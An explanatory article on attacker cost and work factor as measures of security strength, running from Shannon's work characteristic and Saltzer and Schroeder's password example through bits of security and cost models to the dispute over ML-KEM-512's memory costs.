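# Attacker cost and work factor as measures of security strength

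## Measuring protection by what an attack costs

In computer security, attacker cost is the money, computation, time, skilled people, access and risk of being caught that it takes to defeat a protection. It works as a measure of strength because almost any protection can be broken, and a buyer learns little from the word "secure" without some idea of who might attack and for how long. Safes have long been rated this way. A safe rated TL-30 withstands thirty minutes of attack with mechanical and electrical tools, and its owner can compare that with the time a guard needs to arrive.

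An attacker cannot freely exchange one resource on the list for another. Money buys computation by the hour, but hiring skilled people takes longer, and past a certain point money cannot buy time. An employee with a badge starts with access that an outsider might spend a year acquiring, so one attacker can need fewer resources than another to defeat the same protection. Exposure is unusual because it harms the attacker only if someone catches him. Economists calculate it as the chance of punishment multiplied by the size of the punishment.

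An older term for the measure is work factor, the estimated effort needed to defeat a protection, compared with the resources of a likely attacker. Shirey (2007) defines it twice in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, a reference for people who write internet standards. For a cryptographic system, it is the estimated computing power and time needed to break the system. For computer systems generally, it is the effort or time a potential intruder would probably expend "when using specified amounts of expertise and resources". Under this broader definition, nobody can estimate the work factor until someone specifies the intruder's expertise and resources.

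An attacker can choose any sequence of steps that reaches the goal, so a protection is only as strong as its cheapest path, the sequence with the lowest total cost. Suppose a company encrypts a laptop's disk with a key that all the world's computers could not find in a lifetime, but a four-letter password unlocks the key. The disk is then only as secure as the password. If the owner keeps the password on a note under the keyboard, an attacker only needs to get into the office, and a longer key would not make that harder.

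The cheapest way to attack software is often through a programming error. An exploit is a working method or program that uses such a flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and for which no fix exists. The attacker may want bank records, a customer list, or model weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

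### Shannon's measure of work

In 1949 the mathematician Claude Shannon gave the idea its classic form for ciphers in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*. According to Diffie (2015), the paper grew out of a classified report Shannon wrote in 1945. Shannon distinguished what an enemy could do with unlimited time and manpower from what an enemy could do in practice. With unlimited resources, an enemy who has intercepted enough text can break most ciphers by trying every key, because usually only one key produces a sensible message. Two ciphers that can both be broken this way may still differ enormously in the labour needed to break them, and Shannon wanted to measure that labour.

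His measure was the work characteristic, W(N), which is the average work, in man-hours for instance, needed to find the key from N letters of intercepted text. The average is taken over all messages and keys. Once the enemy has enough text to determine a single solution, the work falls as N grows, then levels off. A cipher is good in practice if, for as many letters as its users expect to send under one key, W(N) stays high enough to stop the enemy or delay him until the information is out of date.

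The number of possible keys is a poor guide to this work. Simple substitution, one of Shannon's own examples, replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, which allows 26! arrangements (26 × 25 × 24 and so on down to 1). Shannon calculated that an electronic device testing one key every microsecond would need about three trillion years, on average, to find the right one. (He took 26! to be 2 × 10^26. The correct value is about twice that, and so is the time.) The estimate is fair for testing keys one at a time, but people solve simple substitution ciphers as newspaper puzzles. The solver guesses a letter and checks the guess against how often that letter occurs in English, which rules out a huge number of keys at once. If every test could split the remaining keys into equal halves, about 88 tests would be enough.

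A designer must therefore maximise the *minimum* work that the enemy has to do. Shannon described a game with two moves: the designer picks a cipher, then the codebreaker, knowing the choice, picks a method. The designer needs to be sure that "no method whatever will break the system easily", not just that the cipher resists the standard methods. Shannon added that many systems had resisted every known method of solution and then fallen to new techniques, some of which were developed in response to those systems.

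### Four-letter passwords, and protections with nothing to count

In 1975 the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight principles for designing protection mechanisms in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They added two more from physical security, cautioning that these apply only imperfectly to computers. One of the two was work factor, the principle that designers should compare the cost of getting round a mechanism with the resources of a potential attacker.

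Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated the work factor with four-letter passwords, of which there are 26^4 = 456,976. They allowed that such a password might be adequate if the attacker had to type each guess at a terminal. At an illustrative five seconds a guess, trying the whole list would take 26 days without a break. They considered the password a minor barrier to a large computer that could try a million passwords a second, a speed they thought realistic where industrial espionage or military security was at stake. That computer would get through the list in less than half a second. The password is the same in both cases, so a work factor that leaves out the attacker's equipment is incomplete.

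An attacker can guess a password by searching a finite list of possibilities, and anyone can count the list. Many protections can't be defeated by such a search. For example, if an operating system lets only a file's owner read it, and the rule works as designed, no sequence of requests from another user will open the file, so there is no number of trials to calculate. The attacker has to wait for an accidental hardware failure or look for an error in the rule's implementation. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that it is very difficult to estimate reliably how long such a wait or search will take.

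The work factor is therefore, somewhat perversely, easiest to calculate for mechanisms that an attacker can defeat by persistence, and hardest for those that are logically sound. This matters because implementation errors were not rare. By 1975, penetration exercises on a large number of general-purpose systems had all shown that users could write programs that gained unauthorized access, but the exercises provided no reliable way to estimate how much effort it would take to find the next error.

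Cryptographers are better placed to measure the work an attack takes because they can count operations. They now express this work in bits of security, the base-2 logarithm of the number of operations in the best known attack. Even so, van Son (2018), in *Quantifying Shannon's Work Function for Cryptanalytic Attacks*, considers the effort needed to break a cryptographic system still difficult to estimate reliably, partly because the most interesting weaknesses generally remain untested, so nobody has yet observed how much effort it takes to exploit them.

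### Deterrence and affordability

An estimate of attacker cost is useful only when compared with something. The deterrence test compares it with the attacker's gain, and a protection passes if an attack costs more than success is worth to the attacker. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) uses this reasoning to argue that a system nobody can break for less than $1,000 is strong enough to protect $100 from someone seeking financial gain. He notes in a footnote that the reasoning fails if the attacker can spread the cost over ten or more thefts.

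With standard software he often can, since thousands of organizations run the same program and share its flaws. Schechter and Smith (2016), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, work out what an exploit is worth to a thief who uses it on one victim after another. Let *L* be the loot from a successful theft, *s* the chance that a theft succeeds, *c* the chance of conviction and *F* the punishment in dollars. One theft then brings in *sL* − *cF* on average. Let *d* be the chance that any given theft reveals the flaw to defenders, who repair it and end the series. If all the victims are alike, the exploit is worth

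(*sL* − *cF*) / *d*

A made-up example shows how much the division by *d* matters. Suppose the loot is $100,000, four thefts in five succeed, and the thief runs a 1% risk of a punishment equivalent to $1 million. Each theft is worth $80,000 − $10,000 = $70,000. If one theft in ten reveals the flaw, the whole series is worth $70,000 / 0.1 = $700,000, and a thief would pay $500,000 for an exploit even though no single victim has more than $100,000 to lose. If defenders can raise the rate of discovery to one in five, the series is worth only $350,000 and the thief would lose money on the same purchase. The victims therefore gain a good deal from helping one another detect attacks, and none of them can judge their own safety only by what they own.

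The relevant measure for an individual target is marginal cost, the extra cost of attacking one more target once the attacker has tools, staff and access. The blog Chosen Plaintext (2015) gives an example in which adding a second target raises the cost of an attack from $1 million to $1.01 million. The second target adds only $10,000, so it can be worth attacking for a prize of $100,000, even though the average cost per target is $505,000.

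The affordability test compares attacker cost with the attacker's budget, and a protection passes if the attack costs more than the attacker can spend. Saltzer and Schroeder had this comparison in mind when they wrote of an attacker's resources. The result can differ from that of the deterrence test. A wealthy thief could easily afford a $5 million attack on a $1 million prize but will not make it. A gang that can raise only $200,000 would want to make a $5 million attack on a $50 million prize but cannot pay for it without a backer. Attackers also have limits other than money, such as time. Someone who needs information within six months cannot use an attack that takes five years. Shannon meant this kind of protection when he wrote of delaying the enemy until a secret goes stale.

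The deterrence test requires more knowledge of how the attacker thinks than the other test does. Schechter and Smith can apply it because they limit their model to thieves, who are assumed not to attack when they expect to lose money. They contrast thieves with terrorists on this point. Outsiders can hardly guess how much success is worth to a terrorist, or to a government that wants an AI company's model weights.

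### Upper and lower bounds

To pass either test, a defender has to show that an attack costs more than a certain amount, but most of the available evidence only puts an upper limit on the cost.

A single successful attack sets an upper bound on the cost of the cheapest one. If a team breaks into a product in six weeks for $80,000, the cheapest attack costs at most $80,000 for anyone who starts with similar skills and access. It may cost far less, because the team could stop at the first method that worked. Trying every key also gives an upper bound for breaking a simple substitution cipher, but it overestimates the time needed by trillions of years. An upper bound can prove a protection inadequate if it is below the attacker's budget or the value of what the attacker would steal, but it can never prove a protection adequate.

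Showing that a system is protected requires a lower bound on the attacker's work, a figure below which no attack can succeed. Examples of attacks can't establish that bound, because it must cover every possible attack, including those nobody has thought of. If the owner of a four-letter password picks it at random and the attacker can only guess, finding it takes about 228,000 guesses on average. The arithmetic is correct, but the figure depends on the attacker having no other way in, and an error in the login program that provided one would make it worthless. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that preventing all unauthorized use is a negative requirement, and that proving a system meets it requires showing that the designers anticipated every possible threat.

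Shannon saw two ways to design a cipher that would take a lot of work to break by any method. The designer could describe the codebreaker's possible methods in terms general enough to cover any he might use, and build the cipher to resist them all. Or the designer could build the cipher so that breaking it requires solving a problem already known to be laborious, such as a large and complex system of simultaneous equations. Shannon said the second approach would give "a lower bound of sorts", a fair qualification because the bound lasts only until somebody finds a quick way to solve the problem. The designer still benefits because the codebreaker now has to attack a mathematical problem, ideally one that many people have already tried and failed to solve quickly.

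The security of ordinary software does not rest on such a problem, so Schechter proposed using a market to get both bounds. He defines a system's "cost to break" as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. Offering a reward for an exploit can establish an upper bound. If someone sells one at that price, a criminal could have bought it for the same money, so the cost to break is no higher. To establish a lower bound, the developer offers a reward for every new flaw and repairs each one, continuing until the reports stop. The developer can then claim that a break costs at least as much as the reward. Schechter cites the security company RSA, whose rewards of up to $200,000 for breaking its cryptosystem's keys had, in his view, placed a reassuring lower bound on the cost of doing so.

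The upper bound holds until the developer repairs the flaw. The lower bound is much less reliable because it depends on everyone who could find a flaw cheaply reporting it. Someone who spends $10,000 finding a flaw and expects to make $1 million by using it will not report it for $200,000. A developer who receives no report and concludes that a break costs at least $200,000 has then set the lower bound twenty times too high.

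## Bits of security in cryptography

A cipher's key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1, so there are 2^*k* possible keys of *k* bits. An attacker who tries them one by one finds the right one after 2^(*k*−1) trials on average, or half the total. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher introduced in 1977, has a 56-bit key, so there are 2^56 possible keys, or about 72 quadrillion. The average search takes about 36 quadrillion trials. Each extra bit doubles both numbers.

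The doubling soon makes the search too long for any fixed piece of hardware. Van Son estimated how fast an ordinary graphics chip could search for DES keys if it were rebuilt for the task, based on a machine that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built for that purpose in 1998. The chip would find a 56-bit key in 133 seconds on average. It would need about 11 hours for a similar cipher with a 64-bit key and more than four months for one with a 72-bit key.

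Key length alone doesn't determine a system's strength, as simple substitution showed. A system has *n* bits of security if the best known attack on it takes about 2^*n* basic operations, however long its key. Triple DES, which applies DES three times, has far fewer bits of security than bits of key. With two different keys, it has 112 bits of key but 80 bits of security or less, according to *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), a draft from the US standards agency NIST. With three different keys, it has 168 bits of key and 112 bits of security.

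The figure is an upper bound because it depends on the "best known" attack. Gupta and Rana (2026), in *GAUGE*, a preprint on how cryptographers estimate attack costs, point out that a newly known attack can lower the figure but never raise it. "Basic operation" is also loosely defined. It often means trying one key, which may take a computer hundreds of smaller steps, and Barker and Barker write only of "operations of some kind".

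### Attacks that usually fail

Some attacks are quick but rarely succeed. To compare them with a full search, cryptographers divide the work by the chance of success. An attack that takes *T* operations and succeeds with probability ε scores

log2(*T* / ε)

and the strength of the system is the lowest score of any attack. For example, an attack that takes 2^40 operations and succeeds with probability 2^−60 scores log2(2^40 / 2^−60) = log2(2^100) = 100 bits.

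The reasoning, which Lee, in *Bit Security as Cost to Demonstrate Advantage*, sets out, is that an attacker who repeats the attack 1/ε times can expect about one success, and has done *T*/ε operations by then. In the example, that means 2^60 attempts of 2^40 operations each. (The chance of at least one success in that many independent attempts is about 63%, which is close enough on a scale where one unit is a factor of two.)

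If security in bits is the base-2 logarithm of an attack's number of operations divided by its probability of success, a search for a *k*-bit key scores *k* bits no matter when the attacker stops. Trying all 2^*k* keys always succeeds. A single guess takes one operation and succeeds with probability 2^−*k*. Trying half the keys takes 2^(*k*−1) operations and succeeds half the time. This is why people say a good cipher with a 128-bit key has 128 bits of security, even though the average search takes 2^127 trials.

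The score can mislead the owner of one particular key. A computer doing a billion operations a second gets through 2^40 of them in 18 minutes, so almost anyone could run the attack in the example, but it would succeed only about once in 10^18 attempts. Repeating the attack helps only if each attempt has an independent chance of success. If the attack works on one key in 2^60 and never on the others, the attacker gains nothing by repeating it against the same victim and has to try other people's keys. The 100 bits then measure the work needed to break somebody's key, while the owner of any one key faces an attack that takes little computation and almost certainly won't work, however many times the attacker repeats it.

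### Yes-or-no tasks

Many definitions of security require the attacker only to answer a yes-or-no question, not to find a key. In a standard test of public-key encryption, the attacker chooses two messages, the defender tosses a coin to decide which one to encrypt, and the attacker has to tell which it was. Blind guessing wins half the time, so cryptographers measure the attacker's advantage, the amount by which the chance of winning exceeds 1/2.

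Dividing the work by this advantage underestimates the work an attacker needs. Someone who finds a key can confirm it by decrypting the message and discard failed attempts, but someone whose guesses are right 50.1% of the time can't confirm any of them. Repeating the attack on the same hidden choice and taking a majority vote helps, but it takes many repetitions because a small majority could be luck. In a million attempts, an advantage of 0.001 produces about 1,000 more correct answers than an even split, while chance alone commonly shifts the count by 500 in either direction. The attacker therefore needs roughly a million repetitions, or 1/ε², instead of the thousand that would be enough if each success were recognisable.

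Cryptographers often use log2(*T*/ε²) for yes-or-no tasks for this reason. Lee describes an old puzzle that arises without the square. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that should look random. For any generator with a *k*-bit seed, some quick statistical test tailored to that generator can distinguish its output from true randomness with an advantage ε of about 2^(−*k*/2). Dividing by ε would therefore give even an ideal generator with a 128-bit seed little more than 64 bits of security, although finding the seed would still mean trying 2^128 possibilities. Dividing by ε² gives about 128 bits.

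In 2018 the cryptographers Daniele Micciancio and Michael Walter proposed a single definition for both kinds of task in *On the Bit Security of Cryptographic Primitives*. The attacker tries to identify a secret *X*, which may be one bit or a long key, and is allowed to answer "don't know". The advantage is then the share of the uncertainty about the secret that the attack removes:

advantage = *I*(*X*; *Y*) / *H*(*X*)

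Here *H*(*X*) is the entropy of the secret *X*, or the uncertainty about it in bits. *Y* records the outcome of the attack. It equals the secret if the attacker answers correctly, a randomly chosen wrong value if the attacker answers incorrectly, and a blank if the attacker declines to answer. The mutual information *I*(*X*; *Y*) is the number of bits by which knowing *Y* reduces the uncertainty about *X*. Bit security is the lowest value of log2(*T* / advantage) over all attacks.

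The square comes from the entropy formula. If the secret is one bit and the attacker always answers and is right with probability 1/2 + ε, the answers remove only about 2.9ε² bits of uncertainty, because a slightly biased coin is almost as hard to predict as a fair one. If the secret is a long key, a correct answer reveals all of it, so an attack that succeeds with probability ε has an advantage of roughly ε.

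Allowing the attacker to answer "don't know" can greatly change the score. Suppose two attacks on a one-bit secret each take 2^40 operations and succeed with probability 1/2 + 2^−40. The first is slightly more likely to be right than wrong on every attempt, and Micciancio and Walter's formula gives it a little over 118 bits. The second identifies the secret with certainty once in 2^39 attempts and otherwise learns nothing, so the attacker must guess at random. If the attacker can decline to answer in those cases, the advantage is 2^−39 and the score falls to 79 bits. That seems right for an attacker who can keep trying, since one certain answer is worth more than many answers that are barely better than guesses.

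Lee finds no intuitive meaning in *Y*, particularly in the rule for wrong answers, and shows that padding the secret with random bits that play no part in the game can change the score. He instead defines security as the work an attack must do before an observer who sees only wins and losses can tell it from blind guessing. This also gives roughly *T*/ε for searches and *T*/ε² for yes-or-no tasks. But the observer cannot see which answers were certain, so both attacks in the example score about 121 bits. The two definitions differ by about 40 bits on the second attack, a factor of a trillion in work, but agree on a plain key search.

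### From bits to time, energy and money

Converting bits into time requires an assumption about how fast the attacker works. Bitcoin mining shows roughly how fast a single repetitive calculation can be done with enormous spending. Miners compete by trial and error to find an input whose hash, a short digest that looks random, falls below a target value. Cook's *bitcoin mining difficulty* (2026) put their combined speed at about 10^21 hashes a second in February 2026. In May, VanEck's *Mid-May 2026 Bitcoin ChainCheck* (2026) gave a 30-day average of 0.96 × 10^21, 13% below the peak of the previous November. Lopp's *What is the Bitcoin Network's Real Hashrate?* explains that nobody can measure the rate directly because miners do not announce themselves. Analysts infer it from how quickly miners find valid inputs.

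At 10^21 trials a second, 2^80 trials (about 1.2 × 10^24) take about 20 minutes. An attacker with a hundredth of that capacity would need about a day and a half. Adding 48 bits multiplies the time by 2^48, about 281 trillion, so 2^128 trials would take about 10.8 billion years.

Bitcoin mining revenue also gives a rough price for computing 2^80 hashes. According to TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Hashrate Slides 14% From October Peak* (2026), miners were earning a little under $40 for each petahash per second of capacity (10^15 hashes a second), a figure the industry quotes per day. One petahash per second for a day is 8.64 × 10^19 hashes. Miners would do about 14,000 times that many to reach 2^80, and would earn up to $560,000 for it. An attacker would have to offer about that much to hire their machines.

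VanEck's *Mid-December 2025 Bitcoin ChainCheck* (2025) calculated that a 2022-era mining machine broke even with electricity at $0.077, by convention the price of a kilowatt-hour. At break-even, $40 of revenue pays for about 520 kWh, or just under 22 joules per trillion hashes. The table applies these figures to four strengths.

| Strength | Time for all trials | Electricity | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
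| 56 bits | 72 microseconds | 0.4 kWh | 3 cents |
| 80 bits | 20 minutes | 7 million kWh | $560,000 |
| 112 bits | 165,000 years | 3 × 10^16 kWh | $2.4 × 10^15 |
| 128 bits | 10.8 billion years | 2 × 10^21 kWh | $1.6 × 10^20 |

The price in the last row is more than a million times the world economy's yearly output of somewhat over $100 trillion.

A hash and a key trial are different computations. Bitcoin mining chips can only run the hash function SHA-256 twice on a short block of data. To test a key, an attacker runs the cipher on some intercepted text and checks whether the result makes sense. That would take new chips, which might test more or fewer keys per joule than a mining chip computes hashes. The table leaves out the cost of designing and making them. All of this makes little difference on a scale of bits. If a key trial used ten times as much energy as a hash, the search would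 use as much energy as one with 3.3 extra bits, and 80 bits would still be weak and 128 bits strong.

Future chips will use less energy, but conventional computing has a thermodynamic floor, which Gupta and Rana mention. Every irreversible operation on a bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 joules of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* here is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. If each key trial needed only one such operation, 2^128 trials would use around 270 billion kWh, roughly Spain's annual electricity consumption. Physics alone therefore doesn't rule out a search for a 128-bit key, though a real trial needs far more than one operation and today's mining machines use billions of times more energy than the floor. For a 256-bit key, even the minimum energy is over a trillion times what the Sun will radiate in its lifetime.

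### Equal strength from unequal keys

Most systems combine several algorithms whose key lengths are not comparable. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is a symmetric cipher, meaning the sender and receiver share one secret key. The best known attacks on it are only slightly faster than trying every key, so AES with a 128-bit key (AES-128) has about 128 bits of security.

RSA is a public-key system. Its public key contains a number *N* that is the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who can factor *N* can work out the private key. Factoring is much quicker than trying every private key. The work in the best known method grows roughly as

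exp(1.92 (ln *N*)^(1/3) (ln ln *N*)^(2/3))

A symmetric cipher's bits of security grow in proportion to the length of its key. RSA's grow only a little faster than the cube root of the key length, so RSA keys must be far longer to provide the same strength. The best general attack on elliptic-curve systems takes a number of steps close to the square root of the number of possible keys, so a key must be about 2n bits long to provide n bits of security.

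Barker and Barker use the best known attacks to match key lengths, all in bits:

| Strength | Symmetric cipher | RSA | Elliptic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 or less | Two-key triple DES | 1,024 | 160–223 |
| 112 | Three-key triple DES | 2,048 | 224–255 |
| 128 | AES-128 | 3,072 | 256–383 |
| 192 | AES-192 | 7,680 | 384–511 |
| 256 | AES-256 | 15,360 | 512 or more |

Moving from a 2,048-bit to a 3,072-bit RSA key adds 16 bits of strength, one for every 64 bits of added key length. Moving from 7,680 to 15,360 bits requires 120 more bits of key for each added bit of strength, and longer keys take more time and memory to use. The draft revises the guidance in *Recommendation for Key Management*, which Barker (2020) wrote for the same agency. According to the draft, advances in codebreaking and the prospect of quantum computers have cast doubt on using a single number for such different algorithms.

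Designers need the table because the weakest algorithm determines the strength of a combination. Barker and Barker give the example of encrypting a 256-bit AES key with AES-128. An attacker who finds the 128-bit key can decrypt the 256-bit key and read everything it protects, so the data has at most 128 bits of security even though it is encrypted with AES-256. If 2,048-bit RSA protected the key instead, the limit would be 112 bits.

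The forerunner of such tables is the method in Lenstra and Verheul's *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (2001), which estimates how long a key should be in any given year for symmetric ciphers, RSA and elliptic curves. Lenstra and Verheul saw no way to calculate an adequate safety margin directly, so they based theirs on DES, which they assumed was secure enough for commercial use until 1982. They put the effort of breaking DES at 500,000 MIPS-years, where one MIPS-year is the work a VAX 780, a computer of the late 1970s, could do in a year. Lenstra's slides for the paper add that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months and that attackers' budgets double every ten years.

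Each doubling adds one bit to the key that users need, so the requirement grows by 23 bits every 30 years. By 2026, 44 years after 1982, it reaches 56 + 34 = 90 bits. But 82 bits would be enough if computing power per dollar doubled only every two years. The estimate also assumes the security margin that suited ordinary commerce in 1982. At Bitcoin's speed and prices, 2^90 trials take two weeks and cost about $570 million, which a large state could pay. Barker and Barker's draft approves nothing below 112 bits for protecting new US government data.

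### Why the measure suits ciphers

Cryptographers can agree on a scheme's bits of security partly because they state exactly what the attacker sees, what the attacker may do and what counts as a break. In the usual test for digital signatures, the attacker can request valid signatures on messages of its choice and wins by producing a valid signature on a different message. Anyone who claims that a scheme is weaker than advertised can publish an attack, and others can check whether it wins and count its operations.

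Extra strength requires little extra computation from the defender. AES-256 puts data through 14 rounds of scrambling where AES-128 uses 10, so it takes about 40% more computation, but the key search becomes 2^128 times longer. By contrast, a company that doubles its spending on guards has no reason to expect that a burglar's costs will double. Because strength grows so quickly with key length, a designer can allow for large errors in estimating the attacker's budget. Ten extra bits make up for a thousandfold underestimate, and twenty make up for a millionfold one.

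Mathematicians have proved almost nothing about how hard cryptographic algorithms are to break. Gupta and Rana compare the claimed strength of an algorithm with the best lower bound that anyone can prove, and find that for essentially every algorithm in use, including AES, the gap is nearly as large as the claimed strength. Confidence in these algorithms comes instead from decades of public attempts to break them by people who would have made their names by succeeding. In slides from 1999, Lenstra still treated trying every key as the best attack on DES, which had been introduced 22 years earlier. This record is good evidence of strength, though an intelligence agency that found a faster attack would have good reason to keep it secret.

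The figure also covers only the algorithm, not easier attacks on its implementation, key storage or users. Barker and Barker assume in their estimates that users generate and handle keys according to strict rules, but acknowledge in their draft that people often don't. They also warn that a program or device running a sound algorithm may leak information about the key. Such failures can greatly reduce security. If a program derives a 128-bit key only from the time of day in seconds, it can produce just 86,400 different keys, equivalent to a little over 16 bits, and a laptop can try them all in less than a second.

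## How cost assumptions and new attacks change a cryptographic estimate

Counting operations works well for a key search, which needs almost no memory. Many faster attacks save operations by storing a lot of data, so their estimated cost depends on the price assigned to storage. One standard example is encrypting twice with DES under two different 56-bit keys. Trying every pair of keys takes up to 2^112 trials. An attacker who has a message and its encrypted form can instead encrypt the message under all 2^56 possible first keys, store the results, then decrypt the encrypted form under each possible second key and look for a match. This takes only about 2^57 operations, but the stored list fills roughly a million terabytes.

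A cost model defines which resources count and how to weight them. If only operations count, double DES has 57 bits of security, because a meet-in-the-middle attack breaks it in 2^57 operations. If cost is operations multiplied by stored entries, that attack costs 2^113, and trying every pair of keys becomes the best attack at 2^112. Both cost models are reasonable, but their security estimates differ by 55 bits and are based on different attacks.

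Gupta and Rana turn this into a formula. Suppose a known attack *A* takes *T* steps and *M* units of memory. The strength of a system is then

the minimum, over all known attacks *A*, of log2 *T* + *c* · log2 *M*

with further terms for any other resource that counts, such as quantum hardware. The weight *c* is 0 if memory is free and 1 if the cost is time multiplied by memory. Raising the weight can raise the result or leave it unchanged, whereas a new attack can only lower it or leave it unchanged.

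### ML-KEM-768 and AES-192

ML-KEM, originally called Kyber, is a method for agreeing on secret keys that NIST standardized in August 2024 to replace systems that a quantum computer could break. It comes in three sizes, 512, 768 and 1,024. To break it, an attacker has to find an unusually short vector between two points of a lattice, a regular grid in hundreds of dimensions. The fastest known method is sieving, which repeatedly combines stored vectors to make shorter ones. Sieving in a block of *β* dimensions takes about 2^(0.292*β*) steps and stores about 2^(0.2075*β*) vectors.

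For ML-KEM-768, Gupta and Rana use a block size of 637. If only time counts, the attack's work factor is 0.292 × 637 = 186 bits. If time is multiplied by memory, the exponents add up to 0.4995, and the work factor is 0.4995 × 637 = 318 bits. NIST compares this parameter set with a key search on AES-192, which uses so little memory that its work factor is 192 bits by either measure.

| What counts | ML-KEM-768 | AES-192 |
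|---|---|---|
| Time | 186 | 192 |
| Time × memory | 318 | 192 |
| Time on a quantum computer | 169 | 96 |

The last row favours ML-KEM because a quantum computer could find an AES key in about the square root of the usual number of trials but would speed up sieving only a little.

The ranking in the first row reverses when 186 + 132*c* reaches 192, at *c* = 0.045. Gupta and Rana describe this as pricing memory at 4.5% of time, but *c* multiplies the logarithm of the memory, so it is not an exchange rate between gigabytes and hours. A weight of 0.045 multiplies the cost of the attack by about 2^6, or 64. The ranking therefore reverses if memory makes each step cost about 64 times as much as its computation alone, which is a modest increase for an attack that stores 2^132 vectors.

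The preprint dates from September 2026 and has not yet been reviewed, and its inputs should be treated with caution. Kyber's designers used a block size of 625 with this formula, which gives 182 bits, and kept 637 for a more detailed estimate. Using 625 instead of 637 moves the crossing point from 0.045 to 0.073.

A bigger problem is that the two figures use different units. The 192 bits for AES count key trials, each of which takes about 2^15 bit operations, while the 186 bits for ML-KEM count sieving steps. *ROUND 2 OFFICIAL COMMENT*, a contribution to NIST's public review of Kyber, lists what the simple formula leaves out, including the logic operations in each step and the number of times an attacker has to repeat the search. The designers' detailed estimate includes both and puts the attack at 2^215 operations. On the same scale, an AES-192 search takes about 2^207. ML-KEM-768 is then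 harder to break even if memory is not counted, so there is no crossing point.

Gupta and Rana also contradict themselves. Their abstract gives a 4–5% threshold for ML-KEM-512, but their own calculation gives 12%. According to the abstract, NIST counts memory toward the cost of an attack and the French and German agencies, ANSSI and BSI, do not, but a later passage reverses this. The ranking does depend on the cost model, as they argue, but the 4.5% figure is unreliable.

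Multiplying time by memory is also questionable because it counts the cost of the whole memory for the whole attack, although a single processor uses only a tiny part of it at any moment. In *The Full Cost of Cryptanalytic Attacks* (2004), Michael Wiener proposed counting the cost of every component, including processors, memory and the wires between them, for as long as the attack occupies it. By this measure, an attacker can save by adding processors to finish sooner and release the memory. But connecting more processors to the same memory takes more wire, which limits the saving.

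One of Wiener's examples is Shanks' method, an attack that works on elliptic-curve systems. With *n* possible keys, it takes about *n*^(1/2) steps and stores about as many entries. Multiplying time by memory gives *n*, and the full cost of the best machine is about *n*^(2/3). For a 256-bit key, the estimate is 2^128 if only steps are counted, 2^171 at full cost, and 2^256 if time is multiplied by memory.

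The price of memory affects a security estimate only when no low-memory attack is nearly as fast as the best high-memory attack. It doesn't change the 128 bits of security of a 256-bit elliptic-curve key, because one attack on such a key takes about 2^128 steps and needs little memory. It matters a great deal for lattices of the size used in ML-KEM, because the known low-memory methods are far slower than sieving.

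### The dispute over ML-KEM-512

NIST's lowest security category requires a system to be at least as hard to break as AES-128, whose key search takes about 2^143 bit operations. In *Parameter selection for the selected algorithms* (November 2022), Moody announced that NIST planned to standardize the smallest version of Kyber, then called Kyber-512. He acknowledged that it might fall a few bits short of the required level if one counted only logic operations. But the best attacks also needed huge amounts of memory, and he thought it unlikely that accessing this memory would ever take so few resources that Kyber-512 fell below that level.

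His colleague Ray Perlner gave the reasoning a week later in the same discussion. MATZOV, a unit of the Israeli military, had published an attack that April that it estimated would take 2^137 bit operations, not counting memory access. Memory access therefore had to add only 6 bits. Estimates by the designers of two rival lattice systems, NTRU and NTRU Prime, suggested it would add 20 to 40.

Perlner also considered the known uncertainties about sieving, which at worst could lower the estimate by another 16 bits. That would leave 121 bits, or 141 with the lower allowance for memory and 161 with the higher one. Only the highest total exceeds 143. The middle one is 2 bits short, but the lower allowance already assumed a sieving method that nobody had yet produced. Perlner concluded that a lot would have to go wrong at the same time. As practical evidence, he cited the largest sieving computation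 he knew of, which ran on graphics chips. Slow memory access had forced the researchers to choose settings that would be inefficient if memory access took no time.

The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, one of NTRU Prime's designers, objected that NIST had multiplied costs it should have added. Suppose an attack runs for 2^90 rounds, and each round needs 2^20 bit operations of computation and a memory access equivalent to 2^30 bit operations. The costs within a round add up, so the total is 2^90 × (2^20 + 2^30), or about 2^120 bit operations. Multiplying all three numbers gives 2^140, which is about a million times too high.

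The 40 bits came from NTRU Prime's documentation, which estimates the difficulty of breaking the sntrup653 system at 2^129 with free memory and 2^169 with realistic memory. The 2^129 is essentially a count of rounds that leaves out the computation inside them. The estimates for Kyber-512 already include that computation, so adding 40 bits to them overestimates the work in each round. Bernstein (2023) pointed out that adding 40 bits to an older Kyber-512 estimate of 2^151 gives an absurd 2^191, when NTRU Prime's documentation gives only 2^169 for sntrup653, the larger system.

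Bernstein's objection to the 40 bits looks correct, and it removes most of the safety margin. He had asked NIST whether it was adding 137 and 40 to get 177 bits, 34 more than AES-128. Adding the 40 bits to the count of rounds for Kyber-512, about 2^118, gives 158 bits with memory included. MATZOV claimed to have improved on earlier attacks by 14 bits, and subtracting those leaves 144, one bit more than AES-128. This estimate is rough, because the 40 bits are for a larger system and are probably a little too many for Kyber-512. On the other hand, about 5 of MATZOV's 14 bits came from faster computation, which would hardly help an attacker who spends most of the money on memory access.

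Researchers have since questioned both parts of the sum. Léo Ducas and Ludo Pulles argued in 2023 that the type of attack MATZOV used rests on assumptions that fail in some cases, so 2^137 may be too low. (An estimate can rise when someone shows that an attack works less well than its inventors claimed. This removes or corrects an entry on the list of attacks, whereas a new attack adds one.)

The memory surcharge may be too high. It depends on how far the attacker has to move data, and an attacker who can process nearby vectors together faces a smaller surcharge. Perlner had called the memory accesses "apparently unstructured", and John Schanck examined that claim in *Structure of memory access in sieving* (2023). Samuel Jaques then argued in *Memory adds no cost to lattice sieving for computers in 3 or more spatial dimensions* (2024) that the surcharge vanishes for large enough lattices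 if the attacker can build a three-dimensional machine. A few months later, Bernstein (2024) wrote that a new optimization by Zhao, Ding and Yang made the memory costs "practically disappear". Bernstein is a party to the dispute and gave the point only one sentence, but if he is right, NIST is back to the count it had called too close.

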